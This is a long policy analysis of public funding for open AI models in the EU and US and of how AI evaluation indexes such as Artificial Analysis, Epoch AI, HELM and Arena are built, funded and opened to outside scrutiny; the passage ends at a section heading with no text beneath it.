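The public total is €10 billion, and private investors would add more than €20 billion.

Public authorities promise to buy compute time from AI gigafactories once the sites are running, which gives investors a guaranteed customer, but they won't pay to build them. The EU's purchases can't exceed 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and member states must at least match them, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026).

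### Who will get the new capacity

The gigafactory plan, as EuroHPC presented it in June, doesn't reserve any capacity for open models. Bidders score points for the number of chips, the quality of their services and low prices for public users. They are expected to use open source software, but the models they offer may be "open source or proprietary".

The existing AI factories don't favour open models either. Their access rules treat industry and science separately, but neither group has to publish what it trains. According to EuroHPC JU, users generally promise to acknowledge the machine in their publications, take part in events and write a report. A startup can therefore train a closed model on free public compute. The white paper, by contrast, proposes that teams using public computers should serve goals such as openness.

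The Commission sees the gigafactories as a way to catch up with the United States and China. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, has said that "a European AI is essential for our future independence" and that the sites will help startups train and run their models. Sharing the cost with investors also lets the EU support far more compute than it could buy alone. EuroHPC's plan for the sites includes services that run models and expand automatically with demand, which the scientific machines lack.

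Open Future, which campaigns for public AI, doubts that European customers will need this much compute. The tender lets large foreign cloud companies act as major customers, so the sites may come to depend on the firms whose dominance they are supposed to reduce. But bidders must show how they will attract a wider range of European customers over time, an EU-controlled organisation must lead each site, and the data must stay in the EU.

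The hardware is another weak point. Stan notes that the chips will still be American. According to EuroHPC's presentation, operators who buy them must comply with any US restrictions on their use, so European ownership of the building wouldn't protect users from a change in US export policy.

Open Future's criticism about independence is convincing, but a gigafactory could still be very useful for open models even if it failed to make Europe independent. If a GPU hour cost €2, the €2 billion of public money for the first phase would buy a billion GPU hours. One per cent of that would equal the largest award OpenEuroLLM has received. The EU and member states may allocate the time they buy as they like, so they could reserve a share for open models without changing the tender.

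OpenEuroLLM's funding runs out in early 2028, a few months before the gigafactories are due to open. Unless the EU renews the grant, the consortium may break up before the gigafactories can offer it any chips.

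## Obstacles in the United States

The closest American counterpart to OpenEuroLLM is Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science, or OMAI. Ai2, the nonprofit that makes the Olmo models, leads it with research teams from four universities. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research, is contributing $75 million over five years, and the chip company Nvidia is contributing $77 million.

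That is about $30 million a year, roughly twice OpenEuroLLM's budget, and OMAI has five partners to coordinate instead of 20.

### What OMAI pays for

NSF made the grant because building and studying powerful models now costs more than university laboratories can afford, which limits what academics can research. Ai2 will train models on scientific data and literature and publish the models in full. Their first uses will include finding new materials and predicting what proteins do.

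The project's computers came online on 7 May 2026, according to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026). They use Nvidia's B300 chips, and the cloud company Cirrascale helps run them. By then OMAI had already supported several releases, including Molmo 2 and Olmo Hybrid. Molmo 2 is a family of models that can follow objects in a video. Its 8-billion-parameter version beat the original 72-billion-parameter Molmo on key benchmarks, and Ai2 published nine new datasets with it. Olmo Hybrid is a new design that in some cases needs only about half as much training data as earlier models to do equally well.

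Ai2 also published a figure that helps with estimating the cost of a public model. In some of its training efforts, 82% of the work was exploratory and only 18% went into the final model. Suppose the same split applied to a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose final run would take about 9.2 million GPU hours at the efficiency of the Apertus run:

9.2 million ÷ 0.18 ≈ 51 million GPU hours

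At an illustrative $2 per GPU hour, the final run would cost $18 million and the whole effort $102 million, or two-thirds of OMAI's five-year budget. Experiments may account for a smaller share of the total for large models, because developers run many of them on small models. Even so, a government that budgets only for the final run will probably run out of money.

Ai2 uses the figure to argue for openness. If it publishes its experiments, other laboratories don't have to pay to repeat them. The savings depend on how many laboratories would have run the same experiments, which nobody has measured.

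### The National AI Research Resource

OMAI pays one team to build models, while the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives many researchers access to computers, datasets, models and software that they couldn't afford themselves. NSF launched NAIRR as a pilot in January 2024 with help from companies including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. The pilot would have ended in January 2026, but NSF is now making the resource a permanent part of its research infrastructure, GovExec (2026) reported. According to Legis1, NAIRR has 13 federal agencies and 28 outside organisations as partners.

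On 1 September 2026 NSF announced a $35 million award to the San Diego Supercomputer Center to set up and run an operations centre for NAIRR over five years (Bruch, 2026). NSF says the centre will coordinate the organisations that provide resources, run the website where researchers find those resources, and train users.

The $35 million award comes to $7 million a year. It covers operations, management and coordination but not research or new infrastructure such as chips, according to *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, GrantExec's summary of NSF's call for proposals. The whole resource is worth more than the award because it also includes everything the partners contribute. NAIRR therefore has a secure budget for its staff and website, but the amount of computing it can offer depends on other people's decisions.

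NAIRR is also better suited to studying models than to pretraining them. If 500 research groups shared 20 million GPU hours equally, for instance, each would get 40,000, less than 1% of what the main Apertus run took. That is plenty to fine-tune a small model or test how an existing one works.

### Relying on the companies

The big technology companies own most of the chips that academics need, and NAIRR relies partly on those companies to provide them. Widder and other critics of corporate AI, whose work Lee and colleagues build on, have argued that even a fully open model doesn't let people participate meaningfully in AI development while a few firms own the computers for training and running models. The same criticism applies to a research resource whose computers those firms supply.

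A company that donates computing time could give less when its customers want more chips. It could also offer credits for its closed models, which researchers can't look inside, instead of computing time. A researcher who studies the failures of OpenAI's products might prefer not to depend on OpenAI's help.

The Trump administration chose this arrangement deliberately. Its AI Action Plan proposes using the pilot to "partner with leading technology companies" and running a "lean and sustainable" operation, according to MeriTalk.

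The arrangement has a reasonable defence. Donations give researchers access to equipment that Congress hasn't paid for, and because federal agencies are also partners, NAIRR doesn't depend on companies alone. A researcher who trains a model on donated chips can still publish everything about it. The criticism therefore applies more to who will control access in ten years than to the research NAIRR supports today.

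OMAI has a similar weakness, since Nvidia provides slightly more than half of the money and makes the chips. For now, Nvidia's interests match OMAI's, because fully open models help bring Nvidia more customers. But Ai2 would have trouble replacing $77 million if Nvidia chose not to renew the agreement.

### A law that may not bring money

The CREATE AI Act would make NAIRR harder for a future administration to close by writing it into law. The bill has 26 Democratic and nine Republican sponsors, according to LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025). The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 on 25 June 2026. FedScoop reported that the Great American AI Act, a broader proposal its sponsors have circulated as a draft, would also write NAIRR into law.

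Under the CREATE AI Act, NAIRR would have to offer a free tier funded by Congress, and could charge heavier users the cost of their extra use. It could also accept private donations of cash, services or property, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. The free tier would make NAIRR less dependent on companies only if Congress funded a large one.

In the United States, a law that creates a programme usually doesn't fund it. Congress sets the funding in separate appropriations bills, normally every year. The CREATE AI Act could therefore pass without giving NAIRR any more computers.

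House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Federal research budgets

Public money for open models and evaluation indexes comes out of a shrinking federal research budget. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told a House committee on 22 July 2026 that federal research funding would fall in 2027. He also promised $5 billion for the use of AI in science. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that this money will come from NSF, NASA and other agencies. The pledge adds some detail to the Genesis Mission, an AI programme the White House announced in November 2025 without a budget.

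The $5 billion is 67 times what NSF is giving OMAI, so even a small part of it could make a big difference to open models. But the government plans to spend it on research awards, scientific datasets and facilities, none of which necessarily produces an open model. A chemist, for example, could spend a grant on a subscription to a closed model. Because the overall budget is falling, any increase for AI also means deeper cuts to other research.

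Yearly appropriations make planning harder. When Congress can't agree on a budget, it passes a stopgap bill that keeps agencies running for a few weeks or months, usually at the old level and without new programmes. ExecutiveGov reported that the House had passed one to last until 11 December. A team that wants to reserve thousands of chips for a year can't easily work with a funder that knows its budget only for the next few weeks or months. OMAI's five-year agreement offers some protection from this.

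Money that Congress has approved may also arrive late. At the July hearing, lawmakers asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that the government was holding up. He said he didn't know the details and that NSF had to be "more deliberative" about what it funds. Researchers are fighting a proposed rule that would let political appointees, instead of scientists in the same field, choose which proposals get federal money. Kratsios defended the rule, saying too few proposals aim for a breakthrough, and promised that NSF would still award grants on merit. If the rule takes effect, an open model project could lose its funding because an official disliked the model's answers or had other priorities.

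Cuts also affect staff. Jedidah Isler, the chief science officer of the Federation of American Scientists, told Congress that 10,109 federal employees with doctorates in science or health fields had left their jobs in the previous year, 14% of the total. She adds in *Written Testimony* (Isler, 2026) that the median scientist takes eight years after a bachelor's degree to finish a doctorate, so the country can't quickly replace those who leave. Her organisation campaigns for science, and most of the employees who left did not work on AI. But a public model project needs people who can train large models, and companies can already offer them far more money than universities can.

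### A higher goal than the budget allows

In NSF's announcement of OMAI, Kratsios said the administration was committed to "the leading open-source and open-weight models that set the global standard".

The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, wants the country to invest in several clusters, each with at least 10,000 processors as good as Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip. It warns that dividing the same investment among many small projects wouldn't produce leading models, because no team would have enough chips in one place.

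Running one of these clusters for a year would take 87.6 million GPU hours, or about $175 million at $2 an hour. That is more than OMAI's five-year budget. NSF's share of OMAI, $15 million a year, would pay for 31 days of this.

American companies might reach the goal without public money. Amazon, Nvidia and Meta all release open-weight models and can afford far more chips than NSF. If Kratsios means that the best open-weight models should be American, he can reasonably leave most of the cost to these companies. But they have little reason to publish all their training data, so they are unlikely to produce a leading model that is fully open.

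### The argument over Chinese models

For most of 2026, politicians in Washington argued more about who makes open models than about paying for them. In early July they were considering how to limit American companies' exposure to Chinese models, according to ChinaTechNews' *The AI Race Between Washington And Beijing Continues* (2026). Two House committees had been investigating since April, when they wrote to companies including Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

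Supporters of limits on Chinese models compare them with Huawei network equipment. American carriers bought the equipment for years because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argues that models are even harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without telling anyone where it came from.

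That is a good argument for keeping records of which models a company uses, but a weaker one for a ban. The committee says that replacing a model can take months, which is expensive but much easier than replacing equipment on thousands of phone masts. A ban would also be hard to enforce because copies are difficult to trace.

Later in July, Microsoft and the other companies behind the industry letter on open weights answered differently, writing that the country's success in AI would depend more on "a strong, open ecosystem" than on any one frontier model.

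### The testing exemption

In early August the White House showed technology companies a voluntary plan for testing advanced models for cybersecurity risks before release. The plan would cover the best models from American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic but exempt open-weight models, according to three unnamed people cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

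Other unnamed sources said that open models weren't included yet but could be later, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). It was also unclear how the plan would treat Chinese models, because the White House hadn't published it. A plan that focused on American developers and exempted open models would leave out Chinese open-weight models for both reasons.

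The exemption sensibly spares universities and other developers of weaker models some work. But it also covers the strongest open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. An exemption based on a model's abilities could exclude them.

The exemption could make American open models harder to sell, because a bank or a federal agency might want evidence that somebody has tested a model. A voluntary government test would be a cheap way for a developer to provide that evidence.

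### The critical-technology list

On 20 August, *The Next Web* described a new White House strategy that names 15 technologies the country intends to lead in for national security. One is AI and autonomy, which has 12 subfields. Stan (2026) points out in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that open-weight AI isn't one of those subfields and that the 24-page document mentions neither open weights nor open source software.

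The omission is weak evidence that the administration had lost interest in open models. The subfields are capabilities such as robotics and planning, whereas open weights are a way of releasing a model. The strategy also states that its lists aren't complete, and the White House was still due to publish a separate plan for AI. But officials did write a national security strategy for AI without discussing open models, only weeks after hundreds of companies had called them essential to American leadership.

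### The Open-Source AI Leadership Act

Congress took up the subject more directly on 1 September, when a House subcommittee approved the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, sponsored by Gabe Evans, a Republican from Colorado. House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Markup of 12 Bills, Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade* (2026) lists the bill as H.R. 10152. It still needed the approval of the full committee, the House and the Senate.

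The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would give the Department of Commerce two main jobs, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026). The department would look for barriers to using American open models, work with companies and startups, and develop policies to help. It would also assess the risks of models from "foreign adversaries", including censorship, data theft and help with building weapons, and publish how these models compare with American open models on cost and performance.

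In describing the bill, Evans mentions no grants, computing time or other funding for developers. Commerce might find that American open models need more chips, but it would have to ask Congress for the money to provide them.

The bill defines a "qualified open model" by who makes it. The developer must be American, and no country on the government's list of adversaries may control it. Evans's summary doesn't mention any duty to publish training data. This sorts some well-known models oddly:

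| Model | Released with its training data? | Treatment under the bill, as Evans describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo (Ai2) | Yes | Eligible for support |
| Ergo (Amazon) | No | Eligible for support |
| Apertus (Swiss universities) | Yes | Neither supported nor treated as a threat |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | No | Risk assessment |

Commerce would therefore support Olmo and Ergo in the same way, although only Olmo lets other people repeat the training. It's harder to say how the department should treat an American company's adaptation of Kimi, because the company would have done some of the development, but most of what the model can do would come from Moonshot's training.

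In her June testimony, Isler welcomed the bill because it would clarify the Department of Commerce's responsibilities. She also warned that studies and commissions help only if somebody acts on their recommendations. She wants the government to pay for evaluation and secure deployment in addition to promoting openness.

Chinese state media were more critical. Global Times' *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026) argues that the bill reveals American anxiety about China's success with open source AI and turns technology into a geopolitical battleground. The article exaggerates the bill's progress, reporting that "the US Congress" had advanced it when only a subcommittee had voted. But its objection to the definition has merit. Open source projects benefit from contributors in many countries, and the bill gives American officials no reason to support a good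 model from Switzerland.

### What House Republicans asked for in November

The two House committees reported on 20 November that US strategy does not give American companies a good alternative to expensive closed models. Their investigation examined this question and how those companies buy Chinese models, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

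The chairmen of both committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, asked President Trump to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computers. They also wanted federal agencies to use these models, which they said would make private companies more confident about doing the same. They made the appeal hours after Trump returned from a friendly meeting with Xi Jinping, according to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Two days earlier, Reuters had reported that the administration was considering making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, which would discourage the practice without forbidding it.

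The request for computing time goes further than Evans's bill, because it would give developers something they otherwise have to buy. Whether it would help depends on why companies choose Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee found that the reasons are low cost, near-frontier performance and the freedom to adapt the models.

The performance gap had become fairly small by early December, when Amazon's Ergo was about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro by Raschka's figures. Price may be the bigger problem. The committee says Chinese developers are running at heavy losses, supported by state investment funds and subsidised computing. American companies would struggle to match their prices without subsidies of their own.

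But the committee also reports that Chinese developers have begun to ask for more, and that some of their new licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. DeepSeek raised its prices in August. If this continues, the price gap will shrink without any American subsidy.

The likely applicants also probably don't need free computing time. The American open-weight models that Reuters lists come from Meta, Nvidia and a startup called Thinking Machines. Nvidia makes the chips, and Meta already owns a great many of them. Unless the government bought more machines, any hours it gave to companies would reduce the hours now available to scientists. Free computing time would help a startup or a nonprofit more, and the government could ask for the training data in return.

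Buying the models is easier to justify. An agency that needs software anyway can choose an American open-weight model, run it on its own machines and save money if the model does the job. This gives developers customers without a new research programme, but it doesn't help scientists who need to see how the model was trained.

### Three aims that need different models

American politicians and campaigners often give several reasons at once for supporting open models. In announcing OMAI, NSF promised both better tools for scientists and open models that enhance "America's global AI dominance". Campaigners for public AI add that a few companies have too much power. Each of these reasons would lead a government to fund something different.

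| Aim | What to fund | Who might get the money |
|---|---|---|
| Compete with China | A strong, cheap American open-weight model | Companies such as Amazon, or a well-funded startup |
| Support science | A fully open model, with its data and intermediate versions | Ai2, universities |
| Limit corporate power | Models that anyone can host, plus computers and software that no single company controls | Public computing centres, nonprofits, volunteer projects |

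In competition with China, the number of people who use the model matters most. A business that switches from Kimi to Ergo rarely cares whether Amazon has published its training data, so a funder that insisted on full openness would pay more, and might get a weaker model, without gaining many users.

A scientist who needs the training data has nearly the opposite priorities, and may choose Olmo even though many models score higher. It also doesn't matter much who made the model. An American biologist can learn as much from Apertus, which the Swiss have already paid for, as from Olmo.

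Public funding for an open model can still add to a company's power. If the government helped Amazon build the best open-weight model, Amazon would gain cloud customers. To limit that power, Lee and colleagues want governments to steadily fund the software that runs models on people's own machines, such as llama.cpp, and to check how much influence chip companies have over it. NAIRR could also help if Congress bought it computers of its own.

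The aims partly overlap. OMAI is mainly a science project, but companies can build products on Olmo, and Ai2's published methods may help startups challenge larger firms. Still, Ai2 can't be expected to beat Moonshot on $30 million a year, and officials who judged OMAI by that standard might cancel a project that was meeting its scientific aims.

The conflict is clearest with Chinese models. A ban on them would help American developers win customers, at least at home. But it would also remove the cheapest competition to OpenAI and Anthropic, and stop American researchers from studying some of the strongest open-weight models.

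## What an evaluation index is and which parts can be open

Campaigners want public money for open evaluation indexes as well as open models. Many estimates of how far open models trail closed ones rely on the combined score from one of these indexes, so whoever runs an index has some influence over which models look worth funding or buying.

### Why developers' own scores are hard to compare

Developers usually publish benchmark scores with a new model, but they choose which benchmarks to mention. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers the announcements of 139 models that 11 major developers released in 2025. The announcements mentioned 231 benchmarks in total. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) were mentioned for only one model. The most frequently mentioned benchmark,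 a set of competition mathematics problems called AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements.

Developers also disagree about what a benchmark measures. The LiveCodeBench paper describes the benchmark as a coding test, but only 53.7% of the announcements presented it as one. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have all listed it under reasoning.

Some of this variety is reasonable. The study covers models that generate images, audio or video as well as text, and mathematics tests don't apply to image generators. Developers may also report more scores in technical documents, which the study excluded. Still, someone comparing two chatbots will often find that their developers reported different tests.

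Missing scores are hard to interpret too. The Indian models Param2 and Krutrim-2 have no published score on the science test GPQA Diamond. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), outsiders can't tell whether the developers never ran the test or withheld the result.

Companies choose among the tests and also write many of them. Industry employed 43.9% of the benchmark authors in Baack and colleagues' data, and 49.3% of those whose benchmarks were published in 2025. Governments employed 0.4%.

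Developers seem to keep using a benchmark after its mistakes are known. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published studies contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60% of the exam's mentions in the 2025 announcements came after that report.

### How an operator builds an index

An index operator chooses the benchmarks, runs every model on them under the same conditions, scores the answers, gives each benchmark a weight and adds up the results. For example, version 5 of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index has nine benchmarks in four categories, and each category counts for a quarter of the total, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

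| Category | Benchmarks and their weights | Weight of tests with private tasks or answers |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench 5%, GDP.pdf 5% | 20% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 15%, Terminal-Bench 10% | 15% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt 10% | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% | 15% |

The conditions include details most readers never see. Artificial Analysis sets how random each model's word choices are, how long its answers may be and how many times it attempts each task. On AA-Briefcase, which simulates weeks of office work, a model gets up to 500 steps per task and no internet access.

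Scoring involves more choices. GDP.pdf tests whether a model can use long documents and grades each task on an average of about 13 criteria. A model gets credit for a task only if it meets all of them, so an answer that meets 12 out of 13 scores zero. A more lenient rule could change the models' ranking.

For work with no single right answer, Artificial Analysis has other models compare submissions in pairs. To fit the ratings into the index, it subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 1,500 becomes 0.5. Scores rose slightly when it upgraded the grading models in August, although the models being graded had not changed (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

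The weights can decide which model comes first. Suppose two models take three tests:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Index with equal weights | Index if test 1 counts half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | 50 | 66.7 | 72.5 |
| Model B | 70 | 70 | 65 | 68.3 | 68.8 |

In the last column, the other two tests count for a quarter each, so model A gets 0.5 × 90 + 0.25 × 60 + 0.25 × 50 = 72.5. Model A leads once the first test counts for more than about 38%, only five percentage points above an equal share. Neither weighting is wrong, because users have different needs. If the first test measures coding, a software company should prefer A, and an office with varied tasks should prefer B.

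Changing the weights also changes the total when the scores are real. Raschka reports that Mistral Large 4 scores 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability, for a total of 26.0. If knowledge work counted for half and the other categories for a sixth each, the total would be 30.9.

Changing the benchmarks can matter even more. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) shifted its index towards tasks in which models work as agents. In September it dropped GPQA Diamond because the best models had nearly run out of room to improve on it. Changes like these made K2 Horizon's score fall sharply between versions of the index, although the model had stayed the same.

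### How Epoch AI compares models that took different tests

An average is fair only if every model takes every test. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index doesn't need this, because it uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*. These predict the model's score:

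expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. The slope determines how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. Chess websites similarly rate puzzles on the same scale as players.

Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4:

| Model's capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
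|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

If one model scores 59% on WeirdML and another scores 25% on ARC-AGI, the formula gives the first a score of 150 and the second a score of 140, even though the two models took no test in common.

Nobody knows the difficulties in advance, so Epoch AI's software estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by looking for values that fit all the known scores. This works because enough models have taken several of the same benchmarks. If models that score 80% on one test typically score 30% on another, the second test must be harder, and the software accounts for that when it estimates the capability of a new model that has taken only the second.

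The method can work with many scores missing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) first applied it to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible combinations. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the current index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, and a model needs at least four scores to be included.

Epoch AI also corrects some scores before using them. If random guessing would earn 25% on a multiple-choice test, 25% counts as zero. The first version of its own mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, had errors in 43% of the problems in its lower tiers, so a model could properly score at most 57%. A raw score of 28.5% therefore counts as 50%.

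The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and in September 2026 the best model scored 166, according to Epoch AI's *Models*. Its lead over GPT-5 was four-fifths of GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Nobody sets the weights by hand in this method, but the choice of benchmarks still affects the result. Adding ten coding tests, for example, would make the index depend more on coding ability. Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model. Some Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ* that a specialised model may get a low score despite being very good in its own field. This could easily happen to a public model for translating official documents.

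The index also mixes scores from different sources. Epoch AI runs some of the tests itself and takes other scores from outside leaderboards. For some older benchmarks it uses the developers' own figures, which may be too high.

### Which parts can be open

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues distinguish a benchmark's content from its design. The content is the questions, the answer keys, the rule for deciding whether an answer matches the key, and the method for combining marks into a total. The design is what the benchmark should measure and the evidence that its scores measure it.

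The SAT, an American university admissions test, is partly open. The College Board keeps the current questions secret but publishes the test's detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

A benchmark can also have public content but a poorly explained design. Baack and colleagues examined five of the most popular general-knowledge benchmarks, many of whose questions are public. They found that all five distinguish knowledge from reasoning but none defines the difference, so it's unclear what a high score means.

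An operator can decide separately whether to publish each part of an index:

| Part | Reason to publish it | Reason to withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Others can find mistakes and repeat the test | Developers can train on them |
| Answer keys | Others can check the marking | Models can memorise the answers |
| Scoring code | Small differences in marking can change the results | Developers can tailor answers to the marking |
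| Model outputs | Others can see why a model failed | They may reveal the questions or private data |
| Weights | Readers can substitute their own | Developers can concentrate on the tests that count most |
| Results data | Others can reuse it without paying for new tests | The operator can sell it |

For example, the problems in the physics benchmark CritPt can be public while the solutions stay private, because testers send the models' answers to an official server for marking.

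Truong and colleagues support hiding the weights partly by citing a theoretical economics study. In it, an employer tells a worker that it will choose at random between two ways of weighting the worker's tasks, so the worker has to put some effort into every task. An index operator could likewise keep developers unsure of the weights, but then readers could not recalculate the ranking or check whether the operator had favoured a client. Publishing the weights seems better for an index that guides public spending.

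Benchmark authors often withhold parts that others could use. *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025) surveyed coding benchmarks and found that 38.2% didn't provide detailed prompts, the instructions that testers give to the model. Only 16.7% published their experimental results.

### Who runs the main indexes

The best-known indexes and rankings differ in who pays for them and in what they let outsiders see.

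| Index | Who runs it | Sources of money or support | What outsiders can see | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | Artificial Analysis, a company | Subscribers, business clients, investors | Weights, settings, many prompts, total scores | Private tasks and answers |
| Capabilities Index | Epoch AI, a research group | Google DeepMind, for the original research | Code, scores, and answers from many of its own tests | Details of some tests that others ran |
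| HELM | Researchers at Stanford University | Academic project | Questions, answers, scoring code, results | Some medical questions |
| Arena | A company | AI developers, for private evaluations | Votes, prompts, answers, ranking formula | Results that developers keep private |

Artificial Analysis lists Andrew Ng and Clem Delangue of Hugging Face among its investors. It charges $417 a month for a standard subscription and sells custom benchmarking to large organisations. AI companies also pay it for private benchmarking, according to Summify's summary of an interview with its founders, so it probably earns money from some of the companies it ranks. It says in *Access the world's leading insights on AI* that providers can't pay for results, listings or changes to the method.

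Outsiders have to take more of an index on trust as more of its tests become private. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of private tests in its index to 40%, to make the index harder for developers to game. Tests with private tasks or answers now account for 60% of the total weight. Readers can see exactly how the company combines the scores, but they can't repeat all the tests that produce them.

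Epoch AI publishes its data under a licence that allows reuse. For tests it runs itself, it has also published the code and the prompt, answer and score for each question, according to Epoch AI's *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025). Readers must pass a CAPTCHA, a short test that keeps out automated visitors, so the questions are less likely to end up in training data.

Google DeepMind paid for the research behind Epoch AI's index, and two of the paper's five authors work there. This is a conflict of interest because the index ranks Google's models. But the code is public, so anyone can recompute the index without a given benchmark and check whether Google's ranking changes. Anthropic has already adapted the code and added private benchmarks, according to *Epoch AI*, hugobowne's page of notes about the group. Anthropic's internal scores aren't directly comparable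 with the public ones.

HELM is the most open of the four. It covers 42 kinds of task and measures qualities such as fairness and robustness as well as accuracy. Some questions in its medical version are private to protect patients.

Arena, formerly LMSYS's Chatbot Arena, instead rates models from visitors' votes. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. About five million people a month take part for free, and AI developers buy the resulting rankings and analysis, according to Asplund's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*. Asplund estimates that Arena was earning at a rate of $100 million a year by June 2026. Sacra's *Arena as Nielsen for LLMs* reports that developers pay according to how many comparisons, votes and prompts they use.

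Truong and colleagues praise Arena for publishing its votes and rules, but point out that this doesn't prevent selective reporting. Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of Llama 4 there and published only the strongest result. If all 27 had been equally good and random error typically moved each rating by 10 points, the highest rating would on average be about 20 points too high, even if every vote was honest. To correct for this, readers would need to know how many versions Meta had tested.

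Commercial funding doesn't determine how open an index is. Epoch AI took money from a company it ranks and published the code. Artificial Analysis publishes its index weights but can't publish its private tests without defeating their purpose.

### Shared formats for results

Many of the scores an index needs already exist, but they're scattered across papers, blogs and leaderboards. Scores for the same model on the same test can also differ. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 in one report and 48.8 in another because the testers used different software to run the test.

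*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a common format for recording evaluation results. Each record can include who ran the test, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the settings, and how to read the score. For example, 0.31 is a good score for toxicity, where lower is better, but a poor one for writing code that works. A second file can hold the individual questions and answers. The team also wrote software that converts results from three widely used testing programs into this format.

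The project began in February 2026 under the EvalEval Coalition, a research group hosted by Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and the nonprofit EleutherAI. By May its database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Contributors can leave most fields blank, and 98% of the results lack the name of the service or software that ran the model. Stricter rules would have excluded most of the existing data. Nobody can quietly delete a record, so when results conflict, as they did for LLaMA, readers can see both results.

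Batzner and colleagues used the format to check some of HELM's results. They ran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared each answer with the official one. Most matched, but on one reasoning test the official answers from a model called Pythia were blank and had scored zero. In the new run, Pythia produced real answers, and a few were right. The team could find this fault only because HELM publishes each model's answers as well as its average score.

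Hugging Face launched Community Evals in the same month. A benchmark's page on the site can now display a leaderboard that automatically collects scores from individual models' pages. Hugging Face's *Community Evals* lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam among the first benchmarks. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) reports that anyone can submit a score and that the site keeps a history of changes.

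According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, a submission must identify the benchmark and give the score, but the date, a link to the source and proof that others can audit the test are optional. The leaderboard can therefore contain scores without supporting evidence, though readers can see that it is missing.

Neither project produces an index, but both make it cheaper for someone else to build or check one. Repeating the tests in the Every Eval Ever database would cost up to $370,000, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*. That estimate excludes agents and reasoning models, which cost much more to test. Batzner and colleagues call evaluation infrastructure a public good because everyone needs it but no single organisation has enough reason to build it.

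Researchers have started to reuse the data, although it's still patchy. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) used five benchmarks from the database and found 45 models with results on all five. Five companies also account for 23 of the 24 most frequently tested systems. A shared format can't correct this imbalance by itself, because somebody first has to pay to test the less popular models.

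## Whether open benchmarks stay valid, and who should pay for them

Published benchmark questions can leak into training data. When questions are secret, outsiders have to trust that they are sound and that no developer has seen them early. Both problems have affected well-known benchmarks.

### How questions get into training data

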